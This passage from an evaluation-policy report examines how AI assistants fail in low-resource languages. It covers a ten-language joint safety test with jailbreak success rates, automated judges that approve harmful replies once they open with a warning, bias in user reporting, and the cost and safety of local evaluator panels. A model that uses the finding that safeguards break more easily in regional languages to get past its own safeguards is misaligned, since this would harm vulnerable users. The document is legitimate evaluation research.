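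This exception does not apply to the staffing and accuracy figures in Article 42(2), so the law already allows some risk of misuse for the sake of public scrutiny. Publishing a model's refusal rates probably adds little risk, because anyone with an account can measure them and researchers have published such results for many named models. Publishing the accuracy of hidden safety classifiers is riskier, because outsiders cannot measure it as easily. A developer could give those figures to regulators immediately and publish them after fixing the worst gaps.

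The risk of misuse is a much weaker reason to withhold results about ordinary mistakes. Nobody can do much harm by knowing that an assistant often mistranslates appointment times, but a patient who knows this can check the time with the hospital. A developer that withholds both kinds of result for security reasons keeps useful warnings from its users.

Companies can also object that published figures invite unfair comparisons. In its report for 2025, OpenAI cautions that differences in services, users and legal duties may make data from different companies or periods hard to compare. The platforms' recall figures support this, because a company that searches thoroughly for missed violations will report a lower recall than one that barely looks, and readers may judge it more harshly for being more careful. Withholding the figures would prevent any comparison, but publishing them with the method,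 sample size and margin of error would reduce the problem.

Snapchat's explanation that it does not generally track language would be less convincing from an AI assistant's developer. OpenAI already assigns ChatGPT users a primary language for its usage statistics, and Clio can record the language of each conversation. These labels contain errors, especially for small languages, but a developer could publish its detector's error rate with the results. It could also list the languages it has not checked because they have too few conversations to measure. The list would give attackers little help, and speakers would know from it not to assume that somebody is watching for mistakes.

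## Local evaluators and reports from users

Speakers of a language can test an assistant or report its mistakes even when the language gets little traffic. Neither method depends on a conversation turning up in a random sample, but both need people with the means to do the work and a company that acts on what they find.

### A joint test in ten languages

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies that test AI. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026), one of its members. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second joint exercise, which Singapore led in the period up to February 2025.

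Teams from Asia, Europe, Australia, Canada and Kenya tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two models with downloadable weights, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its instructions. A third model judged whether each reply was safe and relevant. Native speakers then checked its judgments and overrode those they disagreed with.

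On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. Jailbreaking caused the most trouble, even in Japanese, a language with a lot of text. Attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% for the other model. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a single category. Privacy scores were lower in English than in other languages, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that English can be a model's weakest language.

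These scores are a poor measure of whether the models were useful. More than three-quarters of one model's replies to Telugu prompts were in English. The other model sometimes mixed the two languages, and some replies made no sense but counted as harmless. The Canadian evaluator thought the right reply to most of the Telugu prompts was a statement that the model did not understand the language, but such replies were very rare. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts in English and another 42% in Mandarin.

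Local reviewers also noticed problems in the test itself. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's poems as a violation, but in Canada, where the Cantonese reviewer was working, the copyright had expired in 2016. The Malay version of a request to forge handwriting used a word that means "copy", which made the request sound innocent.

### Where people and the automated judge disagreed

The judge and the human reviewers disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages they disagreed in 5% of cases or fewer. In a common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a reply because it began with a warning, even though it then gave harmful advice. The judge also missed the problem in a Farsi reply that refused to reveal defence secrets but suggested sending such information through a messaging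 app like Telegram.

The disagreement rate can make a poor judge look good. The Japanese team published enough detail on 400 replies from each model to show how many failures the judge caught:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, replies the judge also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Failure rate according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
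| Failure rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |

For Model 2, the judge and the reviewers disagreed about acceptability in only 19 of 400 cases (less than 5%), but those 19 were nearly two-thirds of the failures. Most replies were acceptable, so even a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with the reviewers only 7.5% of the time. A company that relied on this judge would have reported about half of Model 1's failures in Japanese and about a third of Model 2's.

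The human scores also had weaknesses. Telugu and Farsi each had a single reviewer. Korea had four, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds when they saw a reply again. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have nudged them towards agreeing. A sample of the Swahili scoring sheet shows the judge's decision and reasons beside the space for the reviewer's.

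*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, in which organisers began keeping the judges' verdicts apart from the main scoring sheet. The exercise tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The two agents behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. One judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

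Swahili went from one of the lowest disagreement rates to one of the highest. Hiding the verdicts may partly explain this, but the tasks, models and judges also changed, and agents are harder to score than chat replies. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

### What local experts lacked

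Researchers who build moderation tools for neglected languages often have much less to work with than official testers, who had models to run and colleagues to consult. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 experts on harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Fifteen were native speakers of one of these languages, and four worked in trust and safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

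A major obstacle for outsiders was getting users' posts, which company staff could easily access. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, and Meta, X and Reddit restricted automated collection. TikTok offered research access only in the United States and Europe. A Tanzanian professor who wanted to trace how hate speech changed between Kenyan elections could get neither old nor recent posts. In 2007–08, people had used *madoadoa* ("spots") to incite hatred, but by 2022 they were using phrases from a popular song.

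Some researchers gave up studying their own regions. Others copied posts by hand or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages, which was slow and often produced too little text to train a model.

Lack of money was the other obstacle. Start-ups and small contractors said that large companies wanted their tools and data only for free. A Quechua linguist who contacted Google said the company proposed voluntary work. Quechua speakers did volunteer to label posts, but nobody could press them to hurry, so the work took months. Researchers often used undergraduates to label hate speech and could not offer them mental health support. Engineers in Kenya and Tanzania relied on contacts in the United States for the chips they needed to train models.

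Shahid and colleagues found these people partly through one another, so the interviews are better evidence that the obstacles exist than of how common they are. The interviews were also about social media. Outsiders can at least test an AI assistant by asking it questions, although they cannot see what its users ask.

### Moderators from the same country

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, shows how a company can use local knowledge in moderation. It assigns moderators posts from their own countries, and Elswah and colleagues found that it also applies each country's rules and norms. Its managers accept that Swahili varies from place to place. To make fewer mistakes, the site relies mainly on people and uses less automation than larger platforms.

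Elswah and colleagues found the approach promising but doubted that it would work on a large scale, since JamiiForums had only three million users. A bigger platform has more posts to review but also more money to pay reviewers, so size alone need not rule it out. Small groups are harder to cover, because a platform would need over 40 people to keep one moderator on duty at all hours for each of ten national varieties, even if some varieties produced only a few posts an hour.

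An audit of an assistant avoids most of this cost because reviewers do not have to read every reply or work at night. If speakers from each of ten countries score 200 replies, the total is 2,000, whether the assistant has a million users or a billion.

### Who reports mistakes

User reports look like the obvious way to find rare failures, because one report is enough to reveal a mistake that a sample would miss. But a failure leads to a report only if the user notices it, finds the form and thinks it worth the trouble. Published figures on who reports assistants' mistakes, and in which languages, are hard to find. An invented example shows how far the results could mislead. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of conversations in both English and a small language:

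| | English | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 500 million | 200,000 |
| Failures | 5 million | 2,000 |
| Failures that users notice | 2.5 million (half) | 400 (a fifth) |
| Reports | 25,000 (1 in 100 noticed) | about 1 (1 in 500 noticed) |

English speakers file one report for every 20,000 conversations, and speakers of the small language file one for every 250,000. If the assistant began failing ten times as often in the small language, its speakers would still file only one report for every 25,000 conversations. A company that ranked languages by complaint rate would then conclude that it was serving these speakers slightly better than English speakers.

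Reports also misrepresent who is affected within a language. Suppose 200 students and 800 farmers each notice a mistake, and one in 50 students reports it but only one in 1,000 farmers does. About five in six reports would come from students, although four times as many farmers noticed a mistake. The company might fix errors in homework answers while receiving almost no reports of errors in advice about crops.

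Distrust may keep some people from reporting problems. Elswah and colleagues found that about 61% of the Maghrebi Arabic speakers they surveyed did not trust social media platforms with their content, compared with about 34% of Swahili speakers. Someone with that distrust is unlikely to send a company a private conversation about their health. However, the survey did not ask about AI assistants.

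A reporting form can exclude people, as Facebook's English form did in Myanmar. A translated form is not enough if nobody at the company can read the answers. For languages that people mostly speak and seldom write, such as Quechua, letting users record a message might bring in more reports than a text box. Appeals also need a person who can read the language, because a second automated check may repeat the first one's mistake.

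A company could also take reports from people who never used the assistant. The woman with the hospital letter blamed the hospital, so she would not have complained, but a receptionist who saw several patients arrive six hours late might work out what had happened. They would have no conversation to attach, but the company could reproduce the mistake by asking the assistant to translate an appointment.

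### What five speakers can do

A company or a community can ask people to look for mistakes instead of waiting for complaints. In November and December 2024, a Singapore government agency and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran such a challenge for the Asia-Pacific region, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Participants tested models in ten languages across nine countries, looking especially for cultural bias. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that they got past the models' safeguards more often in regional languages than in English. If "more often" refers to the number of successes, the result depends partly on how many people tried in each language. The challenge is better evidence that local testers can find such failures than of how often users encounter them.

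A regular panel could be much smaller. If five native speakers score 200 answers each, they produce 1,000 judgements. Should they score 1,000 different answers, or all score the same 200? Suppose 2% of answers contain a mistake, each speaker catches 80% of mistakes, and each wrongly flags 5% of good answers:

| Method | Different answers | Mistakes in them | Mistakes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
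| One speaker scores each answer | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 49 |
| The same, but a second speaker rechecks flagged answers | 1,000 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| All five score the same answers and the majority decides | 200 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Without a second check, the panel would report a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Rechecking the 65 flagged answers removes nearly all the false alarms and takes little extra work, so it is the best method for finding mistakes to fix. If everyone scores the same answers instead, the verdicts are more reliable, but with only 200 answers the measured rate could easily be 1% or 3%.

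The calculation assumes that the speakers make mistakes independently. Five students from the capital may all miss an error that a farmer would spot. Voting can then make the result worse, because the majority overrules the one person who noticed the error. Tamil researchers told Shahid and colleagues that male gig workers would rate "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, while women who had received such messages recognised them as part of a pattern of harassment. An expert on Swahili said that people from different regions label the same words differently, and that training a model on a single label erases these differences. A panel should therefore record its disagreements and discuss them before it votes.

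High agreement between evaluators does not prove that their ratings are good. Two people who each flagged 5% of answers at random would still agree on about 90% of them.

At three minutes an answer, each speaker would work for ten hours. If the company paid $25 an hour, a panel would cost $1,250 and panels for 100 languages would cost $125,000, not including translation, training and management. A large developer could afford this, but most of the researchers whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed could not. Paying speakers would also bring in people who cannot afford to volunteer.

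Panels should score answers to prompts they write themselves, so that nobody has to read a neighbour's conversation. As with other prompts written for testing, the results do not measure how often users encounter failures.

### Safety and independence

Local evaluators can face dangers that a company's own staff do not. On 6 September 2025, weeks before a national election, Tanzania's communications regulator suspended JamiiForums' licence for 90 days and blocked the site. The regulator said the site had published misleading content that insulted the president. The Committee to Protect Journalists called on the government to restore the licence and stop using vague laws to silence critics (*Tanzanian authorities suspend online forum for 90 days, weeks ahead of election*, 2025).

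JamiiForums (2026) says the block continued after the 90 days ended. A user, Fortunatus Buyobe, challenged the suspension in court on 4 December and disappeared two days later. Police eventually confirmed they were holding him and released him on bail on 16 December. JamiiForums' parent company is a party to the case and supports his petition, so its account is not neutral. But The Chanzo's *JamiiForums Ban* (2026) confirms that the High Court dismissed the government's objections on 16 March 2026 and allowed a full hearing.

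Moderators who live in a country understand it better, but they are also within reach of its government. Local evaluators who ask an assistant about elections or a banned religion could face a similar risk, even if the results leave out their names. Speakers living abroad could test the most sensitive subjects, though they may not know how people at home now talk about them.

Evaluators also need independence from whoever organises the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) describes Kenya's part in the ten-language exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan reviewers scored the Swahili replies and wrote the analysis, but they did not choose the models or the measures, and the records do not show that they had a right to repeat the test. Kenya had somewhat more influence in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten new fraud tasks and their accompanying tools.

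A company that pays a panel could limit it in the same way, by choosing the prompts or keeping bad results private. A contract could instead let the speakers choose their own prompts, repeat the test after each update and publish the results. Speakers with an ordinary account can do all of this without a contract, but they cannot correct the model. They can only repeat their prompts later to see whether the company has fixed the mistakes they found.
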